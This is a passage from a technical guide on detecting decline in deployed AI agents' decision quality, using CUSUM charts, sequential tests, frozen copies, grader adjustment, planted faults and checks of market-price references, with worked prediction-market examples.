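The log must also contain whatever influenced both the old agent's choice and the result. Suppose the old agent bought politics contracts only when a news feed looked favourable, and nobody recorded the feed. The six-cent profit would then partly reflect the news, and a new agent that bought politics contracts on other days would earn less. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of agent evaluations, lists both requirements for comparing decisions from logs. It also warns against simply comparing the cases in which an agent used a tool with those in which it didn't, because the agent chose which cases went into each group.

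An operator can prepare for this kind of estimate by recording the information the agent had at each decision and the probability of each possible action. Many agents always choose the same action in the same situation, which leaves no overlap. If the contract agent instead tossed a fair coin between the two contracts in 10% of cases, each contract would always have at least a 5% chance of being chosen. No decision could then have a weight above 20, though some of the random purchases would be worse than the agent's own choices.

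## Detecting that an agent has got worse

An operator who runs an agent for months has to notice when its decisions get worse, and then find out why. The contract agent loses money on almost a third of its batches of 100 even when nothing is wrong, so a losing batch is weak evidence of a problem, and a real decline can go unnoticed.

### Decline over months and decline within a run

Degradation is a lasting fall in decision quality over calendar time. A degraded agent handles the same kind of case worse in June than it did in March. An agent can also get worse during one long run, as its mistakes accumulate, and recover completely when it starts a new run.

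*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how the performance of nine older language models declined within runs. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at every link. Qwen2.5-72B reached the target every time when it was two or four links away, 87% of the time at eight links, and 13% at sixteen. Across long runs, the models got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last third. Trimming the record of earlier steps, a common way to save money, made the decline steeper. Current models can sustain much longer runs, so these numbers are a poor guide to when a current agent would fail.

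An operator can easily confuse a decline caused by longer runs with a decline in the agent over time. If the Qwen agent had moved from eight-link jobs to sixteen-link jobs in May, its monthly success rate would have fallen sharply even though the agent had not changed. To avoid this mistake, the operator should compare runs of the same length on different dates. The operator can also restart the agent and give it the same cases again. If its quality recovers, the length of the run was the problem.

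### Why daily looks cause false alarms

Suppose a dashboard marks a day red when its results are bad enough to occur only 5% of the time with a healthy agent. A healthy agent then gets a red day every 20 days on average. If the dashboard tracks ten unrelated measures this way, at least one will be red on 40% of days.

The average since launch gets steadier as results accumulate, but testing it every day raises the chance of a false alarm. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, an agent whose performance hasn't changed has a 19% chance of failing at least one of ten equally spaced tests, and a 37% chance over 100 tests. The average also responds slowly when an agent gets worse. If the contract agent's edge vanished after 1,000 contracts, its average since launch would still be one cent after another 1,000.

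### The CUSUM chart

The usual remedy is a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. It adds up shortfalls, so a small fall that persists eventually stands out from bad luck. To monitor the contract agent's reference gap, the operator should:

1. Set a target, the average gap when the agent is healthy. Here it is two cents.
2. Choose a fall worth detecting, here from two cents to zero, and set the allowance to half of it, one cent. The allowance is the shortfall that the chart tolerates on each decision.
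3. Start the chart at zero and update it after each gap:

*chart = the larger of 0 and (previous chart + target − allowance − gap)*

4. Raise an alarm when the chart passes a threshold, here 50 cents.
5. Investigate, then restart the chart at zero.

With these settings, a gap below one cent raises the chart and a gap above one cent lowers it. The four contracts from the earlier example would give:

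| Contract | Reference gap | Change in the chart | Chart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | +$0.05 | −$0.04 | $0.00 |
| B | −$0.03 | +$0.04 | $0.04 |
| C | +$0.08 | −$0.07 | $0.00 |
| D | −$0.02 | +$0.03 | $0.03 |

While the agent still has its edge, the changes average minus one cent, so the chart keeps returning to its floor of zero. Once the edge is gone, the changes average plus one cent, and the chart climbs to the threshold. Without the floor, months of good results would push the chart far below zero, and a later decline would take longer to detect.

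The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. One per 1,000 decisions means one every 100 days for this agent. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund connects the two:

*average decisions before an alarm = (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)*

Here *d* is the average change in the chart per decision before applying the floor, and *b* is the threshold plus 1.166, a correction for the chart overshooting the threshold. Both are in standard deviations of a single result.

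The gap has a standard deviation of five cents, so *d* is −0.2 for the healthy agent. Setting the formula equal to 1,000 gives *b* = 11.12 and a threshold of 9.95 standard deviations, or 50 cents. After the edge vanishes, *d* is +0.2 and the formula gives 43 decisions.

Profit includes luck from after the evaluator reads the reference, so its standard deviation is 50 cents and *d* is only 0.02 in either direction. Keeping the same false-alarm rate requires a threshold of $12.49, and the chart then takes 497 decisions to detect the same fall.

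| New edge per contract | Decisions before an alarm, reference gap | Decisions before an alarm, profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| $0.02 (no change) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $0.01 | 124 | 684 |
| $0.00 | 43 | 497 |
| −$0.02 | 17 | 303 |

The agent makes 43 decisions in just over four days, and the evaluator waits another seven days for the last reference price. The alarm therefore goes off around day 11, after the agent has bought about 110 contracts without an edge. If the evaluator uses profit instead, the agent needs 50 days to make enough decisions, and the last of them takes another 90 days to settle. By day 140, the agent has bought 1,400 contracts without an edge.

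An alarm from the profit chart is also weak evidence that the agent has got worse. The chart raises an alarm after 497 decisions on average when the agent has lost its edge and after 1,000 when nothing has changed, so many of its alarms will be false. Allowing only one false alarm per 10,000 decisions would raise the detection time to about 1,900 decisions for profit, but only to 71 for the gap.

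An operator could instead test each day's average gap separately, with a cut-off that also gives one false alarm per 100 days. That test would take about seven days of purchases to detect the loss of the edge, rather than four.

These figures assume that the gaps are independent. If gaps on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, the 50-cent threshold produces a false alarm about every 23 days instead of every 100. Charting daily averages with a suitable threshold solves this, but detection then takes about nine days of purchases. The target also has to be accurate, because if the healthy agent's true edge is 1.5 cents instead of two, false alarms come every 300 decisions. Estimating the target with a standard error of half a cent takes 100 contracts.

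### Tests that stay valid at every look

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, however good the agent is. When the question has a definite starting date, such as whether Tuesday's update made the agent worse, the operator can use a sequential test, which limits the total chance of a false alarm no matter how many times the operator checks the results.

One version works like a bet. The evaluator opens an imaginary account with $1 and bets that the agent has lost its edge. Each gap multiplies the balance by

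*e^(8 × (0.01 − gap))*

The 8 is the fall to be detected divided by the variance of the gap, 0.02 / 0.05². If the gaps are normally distributed and the agent has not got worse, the bets are fair and the balance has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The evaluator can therefore check the balance after every contract and raise the alarm at $20, without the repeated checks pushing the total false-alarm rate above 5%. If the update did remove the edge, the balance reaches $20 after about 40 contracts on average.

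The test is a poor choice for permanent monitoring because nothing stops its balance from shrinking towards zero while the agent is doing well. After 1,000 healthy contracts, the balance would be so small that it would need roughly 1,000 bad ones to recover.

### Finding the cause

An alarm shows that scores have fallen, but the agent may not be the cause. The cases may have become harder, the world may have changed, the reference may have gone wrong, or different people may be grading. The operator can narrow down the cause by rerunning a fixed set of test cases on a schedule and by running a frozen copy of the agent on the live cases.

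| What changed | Fixed test cases | Live agent and frozen copy on current cases | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Scores fall | The live agent does worse than the copy | Undo recent changes one at a time |
| The cases | No change | Both fall | Scores hold within each type of case |
| The world | No change | Both fall | Scores fall within types of case as well |
| The reference | No change | Both appear to fall | Profits on settled contracts hold up |
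| The graders | Scores appear to fall | Both appear to fall | Old work gets lower marks when regraded |

Suppose the politics contracts from the earlier example, which make six cents on average, are no longer available after an election, leaving only the weather contracts, which make one cent. The agent's average edge falls from two cents to one, although it chooses as well as before within each type. If other traders instead bid up the cheap contracts, the agent's edge shrinks within both types, and the frozen copy's edge shrinks too.

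Fixed tests can be very sensitive to changes in behaviour. The operator could save 200 past situations, with the information available at the time, and ask the agent every week which contract it would buy. If an agent that hasn't got worse repeats its earlier choice in 95% of cases, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a drop to 80% would be obvious in one session, without waiting for any contract to settle. The new choices might be better, so a drop is only a reason to investigate.

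### A frozen copy of the agent

Some agents revise their own methods as results come in, and comparing them with a frozen copy of the original method shows whether the revisions help. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents forecast 324 Japanese horse races from ten race days in early 2024. Each agent studied past races and wrote a program that gave every horse a probability of winning. After each race day, the agent saw the results and could rewrite the program. A frozen copy of its first program also forecast the same races.

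Xie and colleagues tested each of 29 configurations five times. They scored forecasts by log gain. For each race, they divided the winner's forecast probability by the probability it would have if all horses had equal chances, and took the natural logarithm of the result. Log gain is the average of these values. Giving every horse an equal chance scores zero, and the closing odds scored 0.757.

| Model | Log gain of the agent | Agent minus frozen copy |
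|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.348 | +0.354 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0.296 | −0.056 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 0.179 | +0.367 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −0.280 | −0.304 |

Seven configurations did significantly better than their frozen copies, and three did worse. None of the nine best configurations differed significantly from its frozen copy, and GPT-6 Astra never revised its program. The total score is a misleading measure of whether revisions helped. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished ahead of MiMo V2.5 Pro, even though Kimi's revisions made it worse and MiMo's accounted for all of its gain.

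Most of the improvements came from correcting overconfidence. In one run, Kimi K3's first program gave its top pick a 53.9% chance on average. The agent lowered this to 29.3% without changing any pick, and the run's log gain rose from 0.093 to 0.383.

The harmful revisions mostly followed noise or a biased test. GPT-5.6 Terra tested the value of horses' recent form on the oldest races, where almost no horse had any form recorded, so form looked worthless. It then stopped using form to save on data fees, and its log gain fell from 0.333 to 0.187. Qwen3.5 9B went through 13 programs per run. A race day provides only 24 to 36 results, too few to distinguish a weak program from a bad day, so an agent that rewrites its program every evening makes the same mistake as an operator who reacts to every bad day on a dashboard.

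A frozen copy of the contract agent wouldn't need any money, because it could record which contracts it would have bought and the evaluator could check their prices a week later. Freezing the agent may be harder, because the vendor of a hosted model can update the model without changing its name. The copy would then change along with the live agent, and comparing the two wouldn't show the decline. The evaluator could still detect it by comparing the agent's new answers on fixed tests with saved ones.

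### When the graders change

A change of graders can look like a change in the agent. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes a case in which a change of graders hid an improvement in Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 interviews in 14 batches and scored them on nine aspects, such as delays and sound quality. Reviewer A worked on every batch and was the only reviewer until 21 May, when reviewer B joined.

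The raw scores were flat, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month. But B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's on the same batches. After adjusting for this difference, Zhang and Esposito found an improvement of 0.102 standard deviations a month.

They treated each score as a sum:

*score = quality of the agent in that batch + severity of the reviewer + random error*

Both reviewers scored interviews from the same batches, so the average difference between their scores within a batch shows how much harsher one is than the other, provided that neither got the harder interviews. B scored 0.79 lower than A on this measure. By 10 August, B was scoring 43% of the batch, which lowered the raw average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. Since early May, the agent's adjusted score had risen by 0.48, but its raw average had risen by only 0.13. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment,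 rose by 0.124 a month.

Adding a constant to all of B's scores wouldn't have corrected them, because B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on delays but only 0.13 harsher on the structure of the conversation, and flagged fewer critical failures. The overall difference between them also varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the method would have counted this as an improvement in the agent. An operator can check for this by asking reviewers to rescore some old recordings without telling them the dates. Language models used as graders need the same check, because a new version may be stricter or more lenient than the old one.

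The adjustment removes the effect of the reviewers but doesn't separate the effect of the agent from that of the cases. Between March and May, the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27%, and applicants later began to arrive through different channels. Zhang and Esposito looked for the effect of each update by comparing the two batches before it with the two after it. Scores rose by 0.20 after the update of 12 April. As a control, they used 23 April, when the vendor launched a model that Zara didn't use, and found a change of only 0.02. Each comparison uses four batches, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

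The largest jump, 0.34, came around 1 June, seven weeks after the last update, and nothing in the firm's change log explains it. An operator who tested only after known updates would have missed it. From changes like this, Zhang and Esposito estimated how long Zara could go without an evaluation before the uncertainty about its quality would be as large as the biggest effect they saw from an update. Their estimate was about five weeks, with a range of one to 21 weeks.

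Support tickets, which did not depend on reviewers, also suggested a change in the same direction. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. That fall could also mean that different people were applying, so it is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

### Falls that the main score misses

An agent can get worse in ways that a score doesn't measure, so the score stays flat. In June 2026, reviewers' overall impression of a test version of Zara fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while the nine checklist scores barely changed. The fault never reached applicants. If the form had included only the checklist, the reviewers would have had almost no way to record the problem they saw.

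*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) simulated a similar failure in a recommendation system. Over five weeks, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88, while the number of different categories in each 100 outputs fell from 20 to three. Pandey held accuracy flat by design, so the simulation shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

It also shows that the choice of diversity measure matters. Pandey also calculated normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the categories still in use. It was 0.965 in the first week and 0.973 in the fourth, although 12 of the 20 categories had disappeared by then, so an operator who watched only normalised entropy would have missed the loss.

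The contract agent could fail similarly by gradually buying only contracts on the same few storms. Its average gap might stay at two cents while its results became much riskier, because the contracts would win or lose together. A weekly count of the separate events its contracts depend on would show this change.

### Claude's quality drops

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when its Claude models gave worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in March and April 2026.

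| Began | What went wrong | Effect | Fix began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same user | 4 September |
| 25 August 2025 | A faulty setting disturbed the choice of the next token (a word or part of one) | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and syntax errors in code | 2 September |
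| Late August 2025 | New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the likeliest token | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time | 4 September |
| 4 March 2026 | Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Users found it less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March 2026 | After an idle hour, a bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 10 April |
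| 16 April 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of replies | Worse code | 20 April |

Users began to complain in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late that month. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, shows the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug.

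At first, the routing error affected only 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Suppose it cut the success rate on those requests from 80% to 30%. The overall rate would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points, and detecting that with 80% power would take about 158,000 test tasks per version. On 29 August, a routine change to the company's load balancing increased the share of affected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Under the same assumption, the overall rate in that hour would have fallen by eight points. Detecting that would take only about 440 tasks per version, but the tasks would have to pass through the same routing as users' requests.

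Anthropic gave several reasons for missing the problem. Its evaluations were noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different systems, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

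The company then built evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters. This test can be far more sensitive than an average score, because a working model almost never puts Thai characters in an English answer, so a few cases are enough to prove a fault.

Even so, neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the 2026 problems at first. Inside the company, two unrelated experiments hid the deleted-reasoning bug, which affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. The agent had got worse over calendar time, but the change appeared as a decline within long runs, so a test made up of short, fresh sessions would never have triggered the bug.

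The instruction to write shorter replies passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. Drops this small are hard to detect because an evaluator needs about 2,900 tasks per version to distinguish 80% from 77%, though using the same tasks for both versions can reduce that number. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the prompt. It also promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to be more gradual in releasing changes that might reduce quality.

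Status pages also use the word "degraded" for ordinary outages. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a rise in failed requests on 27 November and a fix six minutes after the first notice. Failed requests are easy to count because each one returns an error, but an answer that is merely worse does not.

### Testing the detector with planted faults

An operator can damage an agent on purpose to find out what a detector would miss. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) did this in *GAUGE* with a customer service agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They made 12 configurations of good, medium or degraded quality by changing only settings, such as the maximum number of steps or the length of a reply. The agents then handled 720 simulated conversations, and a program checked whether each customer's task had succeeded.

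Verified success fell from 0.66 in the good configurations to 0.05 in the degraded ones, but satisfaction ratings stayed nearly flat, so an operator who monitored satisfaction would have missed the drop. One conversation that broke off in the middle of the task got the highest human rating of any degraded version, 4.6 out of 7. A language model judge that could see the agent's actions and the customer's goal tracked the decline better, but its score fell only from 0.54 to 0.21.

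Satisfaction was no more useful on a separate sample of 150 conversations. The task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that human raters found satisfactory, and in 57.3% of the whole sample.

The planted faults made another detector look better than it was. A free check of whether the conversation had finished ranked the 12 configurations slightly more accurately than the paid judge did (its correlation with verified success was 0.87, against 0.80 for the judge). But most of the planted faults cut conversations short, which is what the check detects. Bodhwani and colleagues found that only 3.5% of 1,485 failures by 25 undamaged agents were cut off, and the free check missed the rest. A detector therefore needs to be tested on several kinds of planted fault, including some where the agent finishes normally but does the work badly.

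When two agents differed in verified success by less than 0.1, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. It could probably catch a serious failure, but an operator couldn't rely on it to detect a slow decline.

The operator of the contract agent can plant faults in an old log without risking money. They replace the agent's purchases from a randomly chosen date onward with random ones at the market price, run the CUSUM chart over the altered log and count the decisions from that date to the alarm. Repeating this from many dates gives the average delay, and running the chart on the unaltered log gives the rate of false alarms. If the delay is much longer than 43 decisions, or false alarms are much more frequent than one in 1,000, the gaps don't behave as the formula assumes.

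The operator should also test the chart on small faults. Suppose a bug removes the agent's edge on one type of contract that makes up 5% of its purchases. The average edge falls from 2.0 cents to 1.9, and the chart raises an alarm every 770 decisions instead of every 1,000, a change nobody would notice. A separate chart for that type would raise an alarm after 43 purchases, but the agent buys that type only once every two days, so the alarm would take 86 days.

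## Checking that the reference can be trusted

With a reference value, the evaluator can confirm the contract agent's edge from 39 contracts instead of 3,850, and the CUSUM chart detects a lost edge in 43 decisions instead of 497. Both reductions depend on the reference being right, on average, for the contracts the agent buys.

### The unbiased-reference assumption

Stated exactly, the assumption is

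*expected payout, given the reference value and the agent's choice = reference value*

If the assumption holds, 55% of the contracts that the agent bought and that traded at $0.55 a week later will pay out in the long run, and the same goes for every other price. The average gap can still be correct under a slightly weaker assumption, because an error at one price may cancel an opposite error at another. An evaluator who breaks the results down by price or topic needs the full assumption.

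The condition about the agent's choice is the most likely to fail. Suppose the reference is two cents too high on weather contracts, which make up a fifth of the market, and half a cent too low on everything else. Its errors average to zero over the whole market, but an agent that buys only weather contracts gets two cents of undeserved credit for each one.

The measured gap is therefore a sum:

*measured gap = true gap + reference bias + random error*

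The true gap is the expected payout minus the price paid. The bias is the reference's average error over the agent's purchases. The random error is what remains of each error after subtracting the bias, so it averages zero.

Random error in the reference only increases the number of cases needed, but bias doesn't average out however many cases are added. If the reference is two cents too high, an agent with no edge passes the 39-contract test 80% of the time, as often as the good agent does against an accurate reference. After 3,900 contracts, the false edge would be 25 standard errors from zero.

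Random error in the reference can also bias the score if the agent sees the reference before it chooses. Suppose every contract costs $0.50 and is worth $0.50, while a second exchange quotes prices that scatter around $0.50 with a standard deviation of five cents. An agent that buys whenever the second exchange quotes at least $0.52 will buy about a third of the contracts. Its purchases will appear to gain an average of 5.3 cents each when scored against that exchange's prices, even though its true edge is zero.

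### Testing calibration on past outcomes

To look for bias, the evaluator collects resolved cases, subtracts the reference value from each payout and averages the differences. Only a reference that is too high flatters a buyer, so a one-sided test is enough. The luck in each payout is as large as ever, so detecting a bias of one cent takes

*(2.48 × $0.50 / $0.01)² = 124² ≈ 15,400 outcomes*

At ten contracts a day, the contract agent would need about four and a half years to produce 15,400 outcomes: 1,540 days to buy the contracts and another 90 for the last ones to settle. But the evaluator can use past contracts that no agent bought, and can reuse the result for every agent that trades in the same market. Testing ten agents by profit takes 38,500 new outcomes, while testing them with a reference takes 15,400 old outcomes and the prices of 390 new contracts. The method still needs enough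 outcomes to average out luck, but it needs fewer in total because all the agents share them.

After 15,400 outcomes, the estimate of the reference's bias still has a standard error of 0.4 cents. Combining this with the 0.8-cent standard error from the agent's 39 gaps raises the total to only 0.9 cents. But more trading by the agent can't bring the total below 0.4 cents, so an evaluator with this much history can't reliably confirm an edge of less than about one cent.

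Large datasets also contain fewer independent outcomes than they seem to. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades across about 615,000 contracts but only 255,000 events. The 2024 US presidential election, for example, was one event with a separate contract for each candidate.

The measured return on these contracts depended on how they were weighted. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent on them, although the confidence interval included zero. The same purchases lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when every event counted equally. An evaluator should therefore weight past cases the same way the agent's score does, and calculate the standard error from events instead of contracts.

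### Testing the cases the agent chose

A market can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on one topic. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, a price of 75 cents corresponded to an 89% chance in politics and a 69% chance in weather.

With references like these, the average gap can have the wrong sign. An agent that paid $0.70 for weather contracts that rose to $0.75 would have a gap of plus five cents, even though it lost about a cent per contract. If it paid $0.80 for political contracts that fell to $0.75, the gap would be minus five cents, but the agent would make about nine cents per contract. In *Prediction Arena*, weather bets made up most of every model's settled positions on Kalshi, so the weather case is realistic.

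The bias in a market price also depends on when you read it. Le found that weather prices on Kalshi were too extreme in the last two days before a contract closed and too cautious before that. In *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) report that favourites in Polymarket's contracts on daily maximum temperatures became much more overpriced in the last 1 to 12 hours. They tried to correct the prices with a simple recalibration but got no significant improvement. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that the bias in sports contracts doesn't move steadily in one direction as the event approaches.

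The evaluator should therefore select past contracts that resemble the agent's purchases in topic, price and time to settlement, and test the reference on those. Splitting the data this finely makes calibration estimates noisier. Le estimates that even with 353 million trades, about half of the variation in calibration between groups was noise.

Matching also can't account for everything behind the agent's choices. If the agent buys after reading a certain kind of news story, past contracts on the same topic won't show whether the reference is right in those cases. Checking that requires the agent's own settled contracts, and detecting a two-cent bias in the reference takes 3,850 outcomes, as many as measuring profit. The evaluator can act on the verdict from 39 contracts in the meantime, but should keep comparing payouts with references as the contracts settle.

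### Adding the agent's forecast

If the agent states probabilities, a regression can test whether the reference already contains what the agent knows:

*outcome = a + b × reference + c × (agent's forecast − reference)*

Under the assumption, *a* is 0, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0. A positive *c* means the agent is partly right when it disagrees with the reference, so the reference understates its skill. A negative *c* means the reference is too high on the contracts the agent likes, which is the error that makes an unskilled agent look good. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) links such comparisons to older statistical work on "encompassing", in which one forecast encompasses another if the second adds nothing to it.

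The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) ran a restricted version of this regression, with *a* fixed at 0, *b* fixed at 1 and *c* kept between 0 and 1. On questions from liquid prediction markets, the AI system was less accurate than the market, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111, but the estimate of *c* was still 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47). This means that when the system's forecast differed from the market price by ten points, the best estimate was about three points from the price, in the direction of the system's forecast. On ForecastBench's market questions, where the system was more accurate than the price, the estimate of *c* was 0.87.

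Those prices came from around the time of each forecast. The agent's forecast should add less to a price from a week later, so the evaluator should run the regression on the price that will serve as the reference. The restriction is also unsuitable for checking a reference, because it rules out the negative values that would reveal flattery. The test also needs many outcomes. If the agent typically differs from the reference by five points, the standard error of *c* is still about 0.3 after 1,000 outcomes.

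### NBA contracts on Kalshi

*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) tested Kalshi's prices on 1,421 NBA games by regressing the payout on the last price before each game. The slope was 0.985 (standard error 0.044) and the intercept was 0.006, so the paper found no evidence of miscalibration.

This supports using these prices as a reference, but the result is less precise than an evaluator might want. Almost every game has two contracts, one for each team, and exactly one pays out. The average price and average payout are therefore both about $0.50 by construction, and only the slope is informative. Its 95% interval is 0.90 to 1.07. At the lower end, a favourite priced at $0.70 would be worth only $0.68, so the study can't rule out a bias as large as the contract agent's whole edge.

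Another of their regressions is more useful to an evaluator. Among contracts with the same price a day before the game, those whose price rose ten cents more by the start were about 13 percentage points more likely to win. The coefficient was 1.29 with a standard error of 0.22, which is compatible with each cent of price movement reflecting a one-cent change in value. An agent that bought a day early and saw the price rise had, on average, paid less than the contract was worth.

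Prices during games were a worse reference. Angelini and De Angelis estimated each team's chance of winning from the score, the time left and other public facts. When that estimate changed, the market price moved by only 64% as much within the same minute. Prices then kept moving in the same direction, closing about half of the shortfall after 15 minutes. The shortfall was larger in markets with little trading. Some of it may be error in their estimate, but the later price movement suggests much of it was real. An evaluator who read the price one minute after a big play would therefore give an agent too little credit for anticipating it.

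### Closing odds in Serie A

Closing odds in Italian football passed a stricter test of information. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, built a model that estimates each club's attacking and defensive strength from past scores. He then combined it with the closing odds, after removing the bookmaker's margin:

*combined forecast = (closing probability)^(1 − w) × (model's probability)^w*, rescaled to add up to 100%

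He fitted the weight *w* on six seasons and then tested the forecasts on 2,660 matches from seven more. The best weight on the model was 0.000, and any positive weight made the combined forecast worse in both periods. A second model, based on shots on target, got a weight of 0.35 when combined with the first, so it contained some information that goals didn't. Its best weight was also zero when combined with the closing odds.

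Yet the closing odds were not perfectly calibrated. On home wins, the log-odds calibration slope was 1.103 for the odds and 0.995 for the goals model. On the fitted line, home teams given a 70% chance by the odds won about 70% of the time, but those given a 30% chance won only about 26%. The slope's standard error is roughly 0.05 with this many matches, so the departure from the ideal slope of 1 could be chance. If it is real, judging an agent against the closing odds would make it look better than it is when it backs home outsiders, even though the models could add no information to those odds.

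The fault could also lie in how the margin was removed. Pitcan used a method by the economist Hyun-Song Shin, which assumes that some bettors already know the result. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, shows that the method also assumes that bookmakers make no profit and can therefore indicate insiders where there are none. The method also implies that lower margins should go with less accurate odds, but Goto and colleagues found no support for this in their football data.

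Pitcan's models used no information on injuries, transfers or tactics, so a weight of zero is weak evidence about an agent that uses such information. He also warns that the betting markets for leagues with less betting may be less efficient than the market for Serie A.

### Whelan's criticism of closing line value

Removing the margin answers only part of Whelan's criticism of closing line value, the bettors' version of the reference gap. He also objects that nobody can tell in advance which bets will beat the closing odds. Among NBA bets placed a day before the game, the tenth that beat the closing odds by the most made 16%, and the tenth that did worst lost 25%. He argues that most bettors who follow the usual advice to bet early will have about as much good luck as bad and lose the average 4.5%.

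Closing line value can be a useful measure without being a usable betting strategy. An evaluator doesn't have to know beforehand which bets will beat the closing odds, because the score averages all of the agent's bets, including those that the market moved against. An agent that bet early at random would match the closing odds on average, so its closing line value, measured against closing odds with the margin removed, would be about −4.5%, which is what it would lose. According to the betting news site InGame, bookmakers identify skilled customers by tracking which accounts consistently beat the closing odds. Whelan accepts that a market that keeps moving towards a bettor's picks may indicate skill.

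This reply doesn't cover his point about heavy underdogs. He reports that in college basketball, the easiest way to beat the closing odds is to bet on heavy underdogs early, but their closing odds are so poor that these bets still lose. Here the reference itself is wrong, so averaging over every bet doesn't help.

For example, suppose an outsider has a true 9% chance of winning and closes at odds of 9.00, while the favourite closes at 1.05. The implied probabilities are 11.1% and 95.2%, and scaling them to sum to 100% gives the outsider 10.45%. An agent that backed it earlier at 10.50 has a closing line value of 10.50 × 0.1045 − 1, or about +10%, but its true expected return is 10.50 × 0.09 − 1, or −5.5%. An evaluator can catch this error by comparing past outsiders' closing odds with how often they won before scoring an agent that tends to back outsiders.

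### Thin markets and the agent's own trades

In a market with few traders, a quoted price may contain almost no information. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out that on the prediction market Manifold, a contract with no bets shows the probability its creator chose, which is 50% by default. Midpoints can also mislead. If the best buyer offers $0.40 and the best seller asks $0.64, the midpoint is $0.52, so an agent that paid $0.50 appears to have gained two cents even though it could sell for only $0.40. The evaluator should set a maximum gap between buying and selling prices and apply it at the time of purchase. Excluding contracts later, when the reference is due, could remove good and bad purchases at different rates.

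An agent's own trades can also move the price that the evaluator uses to score it. If an order pushes the midpoint from $0.50 to $0.53 and costs $0.515 per contract on average, the evaluator credits the agent with 1.5 cents per contract for as long as the midpoint stays at $0.53. Waiting a week before scoring the trade may not remove this effect. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi in which random shocks to the prices of 817 prediction markets still had an effect after 60 days.

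The evaluator can measure this by tossing a coin each time the agent decides to buy, to determine whether the order goes to the market or only into a log. The agent chose both groups in the same way, so if prices rise more after the real orders, the difference is the effect of trading. With a standard deviation of five cents, detecting a two-cent effect takes about 77 contracts in each group, or 16 days at ten contracts a day. Both groups of prices are also useful for scoring, and the logged purchases give the cleaner estimate of the agent's judgement.

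Other people's trades can distort a reference too. Bets picked with Pinnacle's closing odds have recently earned less than expected. One possible reason, mentioned by Networked, is that bettors who exploit differences between bookmakers may be pushing those odds away from what Pinnacle's own models imply. In a study of 3,681 baseball games, *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* found that odds for weekend day games were significantly less accurate at the start of the game than 90 minutes earlier. The last price before an event is usually a sensible reference, but the evaluator should use past outcomes to compare its accuracy with that of earlier prices.

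### Agents that copy the reference

A forecasting agent can look skilled by repeating the market price. *AIA Forecaster* cites an earlier study of ForecastBench in which the best AI forecaster could see the market price and scored 0.109 (lower is better). The price alone scored 0.096 on the same questions, so the forecaster would have done better to repeat it. A reader who saw only the 0.109 might have credited the system with an ability that came from the market, and expected similar accuracy on questions without a market.

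The new system scored 0.085 without market prices and 0.075 with them, both better than the price alone. Running an agent with and without the price separates what it can work out itself from what it gains by looking up the price. The run without the price also requires blocking other sources of it, since models with web search in *LLM-SoccerArena* often mentioned betting odds in their explanations.

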